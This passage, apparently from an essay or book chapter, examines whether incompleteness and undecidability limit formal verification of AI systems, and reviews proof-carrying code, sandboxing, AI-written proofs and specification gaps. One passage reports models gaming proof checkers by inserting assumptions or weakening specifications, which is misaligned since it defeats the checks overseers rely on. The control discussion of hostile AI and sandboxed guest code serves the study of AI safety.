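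The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In effect, it works on a whole number x, starting from 0. It replaces x with (5x + 18)/3 if x is divisible by 3 and with (5x + 22)/3 if the remainder is 1, and it stops if the remainder is 2. After fourteen rounds it reaches 12,284 and stops. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which is one reason to expect that even very small machines can be hard to analyse. Allen Brady, who had settled the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

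Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the value is 47,176,870. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but the team had to examine only 181,385,789 because they filled in each machine's table only as its run required. They then wrote "deciders", programs that each settle whether the machines in a large family halt. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and cannot be left once entered. If such a set exists, the machine never stops. Engineers use the same technique, called abstract interpretation, to verify ordinary software.

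The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. The collaboration checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors had also translated the argument into the proof language Lean by the end of July 2026, most of it with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

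The halting problem is undecidable, but people have now determined whether each five-state machine halts on a blank tape. For some six-state machines, the question is still open. Blanchard and colleagues call these machines cryptids and believe the question is mathematically hard. One can build a 25-state machine that checks whether each even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

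The first explicit machine that ZFC cannot prove runs for ever had 7,910 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, produced it with a programming language and compilers designed to minimize the number of states, however slowly the machine ran. Their first attempt had about 400,000 states, which they reduced by having the machine write a program on its own tape and then interpret it. The machine relies on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published a proof that it is independent of the axioms in question. Stefan O'Rear soon built machines that search directly for a contradiction, first with 1,919 states and then with 748.

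The current record is 215 states, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits to Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October 2026. The record had stood at 432 since August 2025, then fell four times in eleven days, partly through work people did with ChatGPT and Claude. The last three machines have machine-checked proofs, but the earlier ones could contain small errors. Several record machines save states by leaving out some of ZFC's axioms. Ligocki and House explain that this doesn't matter because anyone who found a contradiction in ZFC could translate it, step by step, into one in the weaker theory, so the machine still stops if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

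There are (4n + 1)²ⁿ machines with n states, so about 4,200 bits, or a little over 500 bytes, are enough to specify one with 215 states. If we replace its halting step with a call to some harmful routine, we get a program that does what `audit` does. The proof for five states works in ZFC, so the smallest machine that ZFC cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectures that ZFC does not prove the value of BB(20) and that PA does not prove the value of BB(10). A verifier therefore can't assume that a short program is provable.

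### Unprovable facts about random strings

The examples so far are all programs that search for contradictions, and they may seem contrived. A theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in the early 1970s yields many more unprovable truths. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how far one can compress a string of bits. Given a fixed universal machine, the complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For most strings of a million bits, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. This is because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, and each prints at most one string.

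Now let T be a sound theory, and consider a program that looks for proofs of high complexity:

```
complicated(n):
    for each string of symbols, in order of length:
        if it is a proof in T of "K(x) > n" for some x:
            return x
```

The program's text is fixed except for n, and the number of bits needed to write n grows only logarithmically, so for large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If T proved "K(x) > n" for some x and such an n, the program would find such a proof and print the string it mentions. That string would then have a program shorter than n bits, so T would have proved something false. Therefore, for every n above some threshold that depends on T, T never proves that any string has complexity greater than n, although all but finitely many strings do.

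*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives 100,000 as a rough upper estimate of the threshold for most natural choices of theory and universal machine. If you toss a coin a million times, the resulting string x almost certainly has complexity above 100,000, but neither PA nor ZFC can prove that it does.

The same idea applies to safety. Suppose a program contains x, runs all programs of at most 100,000 bits side by side, and does harm if any of them ever prints x. The chance that the coin tosses produce a harmful program is below one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Otherwise the program is harmless, but if the estimate of the threshold is right, ZFC can't prove that it is. The program doesn't refer to axioms or proofs, and there are about as many such programs as there are strings of a million bits. But each one runs every program of at most 100,000 bits, which people would rarely want software to do. The example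 also shows that there can be good reason to believe a program is safe without a proof, since this program is far more likely to be harmless than the hardware is to work properly.

### Whether complexity limits certification

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that Chaitin's theorem limits the verification of AI systems such as self-driving cars. Hasan encodes one interaction as a string x = ⟨z, y, Π⟩, where z is the input, y is the system's output and Π is the policy the output must satisfy. P(x) means that y satisfies Π on input z. A verifier is a sound theory T together with a program that checks proofs, and it certifies x if P(x) has a proof in T.

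Hasan assumes that compliant interactions are plentiful, meaning that there is a constant d such that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ strings of m bits satisfy P. Fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ strings have complexity below m − d, so for each such m, some compliant string has complexity at least m − d. Since m can be arbitrarily large, compliant interactions can be arbitrarily complex.

The main theorem is that for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof follows Chaitin's, but searches for proofs of this combined statement. Hasan concludes from the theorem that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above any given complexity, and recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance.

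The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A proof of "P(x) and K(x) > n" would also prove that K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem already rules out, whatever P is. Certifying x requires only a proof of P(x). For example, proving that a car left enough room to brake doesn't require proving that the camera image was hard to compress.

A simple policy shows that the conclusion can be false. Let Π require that the last bit of the output be 0. Half of all outputs comply, so the assumption that compliant interactions are plentiful holds, and their complexity has no upper limit. Yet ZFC can prove every true statement of compliance, because the proof only has to compute the last bit. The same is true of any policy that a program can check on a given interaction, because a finished run of the program can be written out as a proof. Hasan's own examples include a minimum stopping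 distance. Once a policy specifies how to calculate that distance from the recorded speeds and positions, checking compliance takes only arithmetic, however long the recording is.

For some policies, such as "The program in this output never deletes a file when run", no fixed theory can certify every compliant case. This is because the policy is undecidable, which Turing's theorem already explains.

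The threshold is also a poor boundary between simple and complex AI systems. Raatikainen, in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues against the common view that it measures the strength of a theory. The threshold depends heavily on the universal machine used to define complexity, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports that for any given theory one can choose a machine that makes the threshold zero. Changing the machine doesn't change the AI system whose safety is in question. A large neural network probably has a complexity far above 100,000 bits, since its weights take up gigabytes. If so, ZFC can't prove how complex the network is, but that doesn't determine whether ZFC can prove that the network's output stays within some range.

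Attaching a proof to each output doesn't get around incompleteness. By Hasan's definition, the verifier already certifies every x for which P(x) has a proof in T, and if P(x) has no such proof, none can be attached. The recommendation is still sensible because it leaves the work of finding a proof to whoever produced the output, and the user has only the easier job of checking it.

### From an incomplete theory to an unprovable system

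*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Gödel's theorem directly to advanced AI. It considers someone who hopes to avoid Rice's theorem by fixing a formal framework F in advance and proving in F that the system is safe. The paper presents a dilemma about which logic F should use. First-order logic, in which "for all" and "there is" range only over individual objects such as numbers, has a complete system of proof. But it can't single out the natural numbers, and so, according to the paper, it is too weak and "does not contain PA" (Peano arithmetic). Second-order logic, which can also speak of all sets of numbers, does single them out, but has no complete system of proof. The paper concludes that any F able to describe a Turing-complete AI must contain PA and is therefore incomplete, so a verifier using F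 will miss some genuine guarantees of safety or issue false ones.

The remark about PA is a mistake, since PA, with its infinite list of induction axioms, is a first-order theory, and so is ZFC. Gumbau Mezquita is right that first-order axioms can't single out the natural numbers. Other structures also satisfy all the axioms of PA, and they contain the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus elements larger than all of them. This limits how precisely the axioms describe the numbers, but mathematicians can still state the axioms in first-order logic and use them in proofs.

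The mistake probably comes from two meanings of "complete". Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic is complete, meaning that every sentence true in all structures satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. This differs from the completeness of a theory, so PA can be an incomplete theory even though its logic is complete. A sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes is true in some of the structures that satisfy its axioms and false in others.

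Part of the conclusion still holds, because it doesn't depend on the dilemma. Gödel's first theorem applies to F whether or not F is first-order. Some true statements about safety are also unprovable in F, and a version of `audit` that searches for contradictions in F gives an example.

It doesn't follow that the safety of a given AI is among them. Gumbau Mezquita writes as though the incompleteness of F affects whether a system's safety can be proved whenever that system can carry out general computations. But F can be incomplete and still prove a great deal about a Turing-complete system. For example, a short proof from the program text of the machine that simulates whatever its users describe and only displays the results can show that it never acts on anything but the screen, even though F leaves open whether some of the simulated programs will end. Showing that an AI's safety is unprovable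 in F requires an argument about that AI and that safety property, such as the one that connects `audit` with the consistency of ZFC, and the paper gives no such argument.

An incomplete F doesn't force a verifier to issue false certificates either, since the verifier can answer "unknown".

Haider uses Gödel more loosely, comparing the unprovable sentences to the command "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey. The comparison is misleading because Gödel's sentence involves no contradiction. It is true but the theory doesn't prove it, whereas nobody can carry out the command. The existence of such a command also doesn't show that an AI would fail to carry out ordinary ones.

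### Stronger axioms and supplied proofs

The obvious reply to `audit` is to use a stronger theory. If we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC, we can prove in a few lines that `audit` is harmless. A new axiom generally needs some justification, but anyone who treats a ZFC proof as good evidence that a system is safe is already relying on ZFC not to prove falsehoods, which requires ZFC to be consistent. If it were inconsistent, its safety proofs would be worthless. Someone who trusts a ZFC proof about an aircraft's software therefore has little reason to doubt that `audit` is harmless.

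The stronger theory also has a gap, because we can write a program that searches for contradictions in that theory. BusyBeaverWiki records that in February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine of this kind for ZFC plus an axiom asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist. A further axiom can settle each program of this kind, but no mechanical method can keep finding the right axioms forever. Aaronson points out that such a method could be used to compute the busy beaver function. He describes each new value of the function as a challenge that ultimately requires "fresh axioms". The coin-toss programs are harder to settle than `audit`, because a slightly stronger theory has only a slightly higher threshold. Someone could add the harmlessness of one such program as an axiom, but the reason for believing it would be the odds, which we already had without the axiom.

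Another reply is to require suppliers to provide a proof that their system is safe, and to reject any system without one. The only harm from incompleteness is then that some safe systems, including `audit`, are rejected. How much this matters depends on whether useful systems are among them. In many cases they shouldn't be, because a designer who has good reason to think that a program will never do something can often turn that reason into a proof. This is less true of trained systems, because their designers may have no such reason. But the lack of a reason isn't evidence of incompleteness, because a proof may exist that nobody has found.

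### How often independence occurs

The main remaining question is how often a program that somebody wants has a safety property that ZFC can neither prove nor refute. Nobody seems to have measured this, but some indirect evidence suggests it is rare. People designed the record machines to be unprovable, and those since O'Rear's only search for contradictions in a theory. Aaronson writes that programmers explore only tiny corners of the space of possible programs. Good practice often restricts them further.

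The five-state machines are useful evidence because nobody designed them. They include every small program of a certain kind, and each has been proved either to halt or to run forever. This is only weak evidence about larger programs, since five states leave little room for complicated behaviour and the hard cases may begin with six-state machines.

Some well-known problems about equations and tilings are easy to state but can encode any computation. Aaronson argues that an instance ZFC can't settle is itself complicated, because it typically has to encode something like a program that lists all the theorems of set theory. This gives some reason to doubt that such instances would come up in ordinary software.

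Independence from PA is easier to encounter. Goodstein's theorem concerns a rule that repeatedly replaces the base used to write a whole number with a larger one, then subtracts 1. The numbers usually grow enormously at first, but ZFC can prove that they always return to 0, which PA can't. A loop that applies the rule until it reaches 0 therefore stops from every starting number, but a verifier limited to PA could never certify that it does. The loop doesn't involve proofs or consistency, so a verifier's designers have a practical reason to avoid a theory that is too weak.

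Rarity is less reassuring when someone chooses programs to defeat a verifier, or when an AI agent runs whatever code its users provide. If a user asked the agent to run `audit`, ZFC could not prove that the agent would never report a contradiction in ZFC. ZFC might still prove that the agent will never do harm, if the agent runs such code in an environment where no result can trigger a harmful action.

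## The reply that engineers choose which program to verify

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers only need to know that one program meets its specification, and they usually get to choose that program. This reply also helps against the argument from incompleteness, because a designer who can't prove one program safe can often write another that does the same job and can be proved safe.

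The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this reply after the containment proof by Alfonseca and colleagues drew wide press coverage. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares predicting programs with proving theorems. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. Similarly, no procedure predicts what every program will do, but anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

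### A proof for one program

Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, is a less trivial example:

```
gcd(a, b):
    while b > 0:
        replace (a, b) by (b, remainder of a divided by b)
    return a
```

Starting from 252 and 105, the program goes through the pairs (252, 105), (105, 42), (42, 21) and (21, 0), and returns 21.

It stops for every starting pair, because the remainder after dividing by b is always smaller than b and never negative. The second number therefore shrinks in every round and can't go below 0. A whole number that starts at b can shrink at most b times before it reaches 0, so the loop ends after at most b rounds. (For 252 and 105 this allows 105 rounds, and the program needs three.)

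The answer is also always right. The remainder equals a minus some multiple of b, so any number that divides both a and b also divides the remainder. By the same reasoning, any number that divides both b and the remainder also divides a. Each round therefore leaves the set of common divisors unchanged. In the final pair, the second number is 0. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor is the first number, which the program returns.

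Returning the greatest common divisor of the inputs is a behavioural property, so no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Two short arguments still prove that this program does, for infinitely many inputs and with no limit on memory. Engineers verify larger programs the same way, by looking in each loop for a quantity that keeps shrinking and a fact that stays true from one iteration to the next, called a loop invariant.

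Some addition programs would be hopeless to prove correct, and they are easy to write. Suppose a program takes a and b, runs some Turing machine T for a steps, then returns a + b − 1 if T has stopped and a + b if it hasn't. The program adds correctly if and only if T never stops, so proving it correct can be as hard as any question about halting. Programs like this one make it undecidable whether an arbitrary program adds two numbers correctly, but engineers building a calculator don't have to use them.

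CSER also holds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort", which seems too strong. The loop that replaces odd x by 3x + 1 takes only a few lines, and nobody designed it or the unsettled six-state Turing machines to be difficult. A programmer could write a similar loop by accident. But a programmer who can't explain why a loop ends can choose another algorithm or add a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of rounds.

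*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this freedom helps. AI agents had to prove that whole collections of functions met their specifications, using either existing code or code they wrote themselves. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent writing its own code avoided an algorithm that was hard to verify and used a simpler, less efficient one. In those cases the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code.

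For some functions, no choice of program helps. Take a sound theory T, and list all the programs that T proves to stop on every whole number and return a whole number. Let f(n) be one more than what the n-th program on the list returns for n. A program can compute f, and it always stops. But if T proved that some program for f always stops, that program would be on the list, say in place k, and its answer for k would have to be one more than itself. These functions are of little practical interest, though, because they take too long to compute. If some program for f always finished within 2ⁿ steps, for example, we could add a counter that stops it at 2ⁿ. The new program would still compute f, and T could prove that it stops.

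### A verified operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel controls which programs may use the processor, memory and attached devices, so a mistake in it can undermine everything that runs on it. seL4 is a kernel whose developers proved that its code meets a formal specification. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), it has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the developers checked the proof with the program Isabelle/HOL.

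The proof is some 200,000 lines long, more than twenty for each line of C, and took around 11 person-years, according to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015). *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the developers found 16 bugs in the C code during testing and another 144 during verification.

C is a Turing-complete language in the usual idealised sense, so seL4 is a useful reply to the claim that Turing-complete languages make verification impossible. To make verification possible, the developers wrote the kernel in a subset of C whose exact meaning is defined in Isabelle/HOL. They also kept it small by leaving complex parts, including much of memory management, to programs outside the kernel, which the proof doesn't cover. If effort grew only in proportion to the code, a million lines would take well over a thousand person-years.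 Until recently, the effort required was a better reason than any theorem to doubt that anyone would verify a large AI system.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Nearly all of that effort goes into finding the proof. A checker goes through a formal proof once, comparing each line with the axioms and rules. Someone looking for a proof has to search among possible strings of symbols. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, each additional symbol multiplies the number of candidates by 100. People and programs use far better methods than trying every string, but they can still fail to find a proof that a checker would accept in a second.

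The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro base a proposal for controlling advanced AI on this difference. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they point out that a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes only 300 lines of Python and can check any proof in ZFC in time proportional to the proof's length. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is the easy part.

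So we can use a proof without trusting whoever found it. A hostile AI could write a program with a hidden flaw, but it couldn't supply a valid proof that the flaw isn't there. This also makes Yampolskiy's regress of checkers less troubling. The regress still ends in a checker we have to trust, but that checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for many people to read.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to discover useful algorithms, write them out as ordinary programs and prove that the programs meet specifications people have approved. Each program would come with its proof, as in the proof-carrying code that George Necula developed in the 1990s. Processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would run a program only after checking its proof. The AI that wrote the program could remain a black box, since only the program and its proof would need checking.

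They argue in part that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI will very likely find the vulnerability. This doesn't follow, as `audit` shows, but the proposal doesn't depend on that claim.

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, the proposal depended heavily on future progress. They divided the work into discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the code and the proof "the two really hard steps", and wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

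### Proofs written by AI

Tegmark and others then measured how well AI could do those two steps in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). They gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. (They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which people ask for code in plain English.) The models worked in Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof if the programmer supplies hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the programmer has to write out more of the reasoning. For most tasks, each model had five attempts. It received the error messages from its failed attempts.

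| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The right-hand column contains the figures Tegmark quoted in his talk, though a single model would have done noticeably worse. He also said that success at the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, but the 68 per cent was for one model and the 96 per cent for several combined. The best single model had reached 89 per cent, which is still fast progress.

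These results are now badly out of date. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the lemmas of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. One lemma can take an expert days to prove. The model had up to thirty attempts at each, guided only by the proof checker's error messages, and proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. Human proofs of the Iris lemmas are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. That is less likely for another 72 lemmas, which it proved in Lean before anyone had translated them from the original Coq.

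VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-competition problems in Rust, was published in May 2026. At that time, the best model proved 13.95 per cent of the given solutions correct on the first attempt, using Verus. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 correct. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they translated the problems into Lean with their own tool and allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem, although 71 per cent of the proofs passed on the first. But the change of tool doesn't explain most of the improvement, because when they ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one.

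Larger collections of code are harder to verify. Ye and colleagues used 43 collections, ranging from data structures to cryptographic and distributed systems, with 2,705 specifications. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications when it also wrote the code, but completed only 27 of the 43 collections within the 90 minutes allowed. The remaining specifications tended to depend on invariants that several parts of the code shared, and the agents usually tried to prove each specification separately. Stronger models have appeared since, but a high success rate on separate functions still doesn't guarantee a proof of the whole system.

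A proof checker also needs protection against models that change what it has to check. They sometimes insert a command that makes the checker assume the result, or weaken the specification until it is trivial. In Vero, the grader had rejected the best agent's proof as cheating for 14 per cent of the specifications that the agent left unproved. The usual defence is to lock the specification, forbid new axioms and run the final check on a clean copy. With these precautions, finding proofs looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2023, at least for programs that somebody has designed and specified.

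### Code that an agent receives from others

Some systems have to run programs that their designers have never seen. Alfonseca and colleagues relied on this when they assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any machine described in its input. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and that it could still solve the problems people care about. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people choose calculations that serve a purpose.

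This is less convincing for an AI agent that works as a programmer, since running other people's code is part of the job. But the designers can put that code in a container and prove something about the container:

```
run_guest(p, x):
    repeat 1,000,000 times:
        carry out one step of p on x
        if p has stopped: return its result
    return "no answer"
```

This procedure always stops, and the proof doesn't depend on p. If the container also gives p no way to reach the network or the agent's files, one proof of that covers every program anyone might submit. The designers don't have to decide whether p would halt or what it would try to do.

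The container cuts off some useful programs that need more time. It also doesn't control what the agent does with the result. If the agent copies the guest's output into a command and executes it outside, the container provides very little protection. The specification must therefore also restrict how the agent uses the output, for example by letting the agent display it but not execute it. Where that is too restrictive, the agent can require proof-carrying code, which means running only programs that come with a proof of the properties it needs.

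### Trained networks

The proof for Euclid's algorithm was easy to find because people understand why the algorithm works. With a neural network, a training program adjusts numerical weights, often billions of them, until the outputs score well, and the developers may not know why the result works. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one such network. But CSER's reply depends on engineers being able to design for verification, and a network's developers have given up much of that control. It is sometimes possible to prove things about a finished network directly, and the difficulty depends on the network and the property.

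Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, but that networks will help discover and write them. Another talk titled *Provably Safe AI* describes a small demonstration in which an automatic tool extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and expressed it in Python. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into code of this kind.

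Addition is a very favourable case because it has a short algorithm and an agreed specification. Translation and conversation have neither, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention both as tasks where trained systems outperform anything people know how to program. If the knowledge in those systems can't be extracted, replacing the networks would mean giving up the abilities that make them useful. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software. But they doubt that it can replace work on the safety of general AI, partly because developers who deployed only verified software would be uncompetitive. No experiment has yet settled how much of a language model's ability can be extracted.

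A compromise is to keep the network and verify a small program that controls which of the network's proposed actions take effect. The network proposes an action, perhaps with a proof that the action is permitted, and the program carries it out only if the proof is valid. Engineers can verify this program even if they cannot understand the network. Safety then depends on whether the program's rule excludes the harmful actions.

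### What the specification leaves out

A verified program can still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that is supposed to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it, and the verifier correctly accepts the proof even though the program is useless.

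Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an existing method for generating verified code and found that the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of its outputs on one benchmark. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no clause stating what the result should be, so the verifier had checked only other properties, such as whether the program would finish. They stress that the fault lies in how people report such figures, since the method did not require that clause. In their own system, every program must refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11 to 15 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two benchmarks, which suggests that the specifications were often incomplete.

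People could in principle write better specifications, but AI has so far helped less with this than with proofs. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software issues described in ordinary language. The model's changes passed all the hidden tests for 85.0 per cent of the issues, but this fell to 58.2 per cent after an audit searched for inputs on which a change behaved differently from the known correct one. The model resolved about 95 per cent of the issues when it received a correct formal specification, but when it had to write its own, it did no better than with none. Only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

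This reverses the order of difficulty that Tegmark and Omohundro described in 2023. It is also a different kind of problem from undecidability, because a person's intention isn't a formal object. No theorem can state that a specification matches that intention, and the ability to solve the halting problem wouldn't help. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors search for programs that satisfied a specification but did the wrong thing. This can expose errors but doesn't prove that none remain.

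Even a careful proof project contains such steps. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every VeriContest specification for their own tool. The benchmark's test suites validated 658 of the 1,007 restatements. AI agents reviewed most of the others, but for 178 of them the review covered only a sample of 40. The review found no errors, so the restatements are probably sound, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the proofs.

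### The world outside the proof

A specification for an AI that acts in the world must refer to that world, but a proof can only use a description of it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson illustrates the difference with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that flaws in the landing software's own code would not make it fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so a perfect proof about the code would leave the other 80 per cent.

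The natural specification for a machine that makes DNA is that its products never harm anyone. Dickson argues that proving this would require simulating the effects of a new virus on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson also asks how a user could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and concludes that any such proof would need continual physical inspections to support it.

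A commenter on Dickson's post fairly objects that advocates of verification have made narrower proposals, such as a synthesiser that provably can't produce certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can compare each order with the list, and a proof about that program needs no biology. But such a proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. The narrower proposal is feasible because it leaves whoever writes the list to decide which sequences are dangerous.

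A description of the world can also become inaccurate. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. This is harmless as far as anyone knows, until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The same help could now contribute to a weapon, although neither the AI nor the proof about it has changed. Großmann accepts that engineers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but doubts guarantees for open-ended use, which are only as good as the specification and the model of the world behind them.

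The choice of system also matters, because engineers may verify each of a thousand agents separately while the harm comes from what the agents do together. Großmann cites experiments with unverified AI agents in which groups followed ethical principles less well than single agents did. A proof that each agent obeys its rules is a proof about the group only if those rules also cover how the agents affect one another.

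## The reply that physical computers are finite

Turing's machines have unlimited tape, and Gödel's theorems concern theories that describe infinitely many numbers. Real computers have a fixed amount of memory, so a simple procedure can decide the halting problem for them, and similar procedures can decide whether a system will ever do something forbidden. These procedures work on badly written and hostile programs as well as on carefully designed ones, so this reply doesn't depend on engineers being able to choose what they verify.

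### Why a machine with fixed memory must repeat itself

A computer's total state is everything that affects what it does next, including the contents of its memory and its current place in the program. If k bits are enough to record the total state, the computer has at most N = 2ᵏ total states. Suppose it is deterministic, so each total state leads to exactly one next state, and it receives no input after it starts. If it is still running after N steps, it has been in N + 1 total states, counting the one it started in. At most N of these can be different, so at least one has occurred twice. After the second occurrence, the computer repeats what it did after the first, so it loops forever.

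To find out whether the computer halts, we can therefore run it for N steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. This procedure works for every k, so it decides infinitely many cases.

For example, a machine with 3 bits of memory might store a whole number x from 0 to 7, replace x at each step with the remainder of x² + 1 after division by 8, and halt if x reaches 7. Starting at 0, it goes through 0, 1, 2, 5 and then 2 again, because 5² + 1 = 26 leaves a remainder of 2. From then on it alternates between 2 and 5, so it never halts. Without the division by 8, the numbers would be 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on, and would never repeat.

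The program `contrary` no longer produces a contradiction. A checker that simulates a k-bit machine for 2ᵏ steps has to store the machine's k bits and a step counter of about the same size, so it needs more than k bits. A version of `contrary` that calls this checker also needs more than k bits, so it isn't one of the machines the checker has to handle. The diagonal argument still shows that no correct checker for k-bit machines can run inside a k-bit machine with room left for the few extra lines of `contrary`.

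Melo and colleagues argue that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one, which requires a still larger one to check it, and so on without end. But the checker needs only about twice the memory of the computer it checks, plus room for a description of that computer, although its running time becomes enormous. The regress also depends on people checking each checker by running through its states, when they could instead prove that its short program is correct.

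### Rice's theorem and input that never ends

For the same reason, Rice's theorem does not apply to machines with fixed memory. If such a machine takes an input of L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. We can run the machine on each one for up to N steps and record what it returns or that it never stops. The resulting table describes the machine's behaviour completely, so anyone can look up whether it returns the administrator's password on some input. The reduction in Rice's proof still turns a question about halting into a question about behaviour, but this does not lead to a contradiction because halting is decidable for these machines.

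Many systems, such as operating-system kernels, receive input for as long as they run. There are infinitely many possible input sequences, so nobody can try them all. But the system's total state contains everything it retains from past inputs, so we only need to consider each state once.

Suppose the 3-bit machine also receives a bit b at every step, and the new value of x is the remainder of x² + 1 + b. To find every value it could reach, we start with 0 and keep adding the values that can come next:

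1. From 0 it can reach 1 or 2.
2. From 1 it can reach 2 or 3, and from 2 it can reach 5 or 6.
3. From 3, 5 and 6 it can reach only 2, 3, 5 and 6, which are already in the collection.

The search is complete, and it proves that no sequence of inputs, however long, makes x equal to 7. If the specification forbade 6 instead, the search would find the violating path 0, 2, 6, which occurs when b is 1 twice in a row. A verifier can handle randomness the same way, by treating each random choice as an input and following every possibility.

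This is the simplest case of model checking. Clarke's *Model Checking* traces the method to work in the early 1980s by Clarke and his students E. A. Emerson and A. P. Sistla, and independently by Joseph Sifakis and J. P. Queille. Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking* quotes his 1981 paper with Emerson, which argued that "proof construction is unnecessary in the case of finite state concurrent systems". (In a concurrent system, several parts run at the same time.) A search of the states could replace a proof devised by hand.

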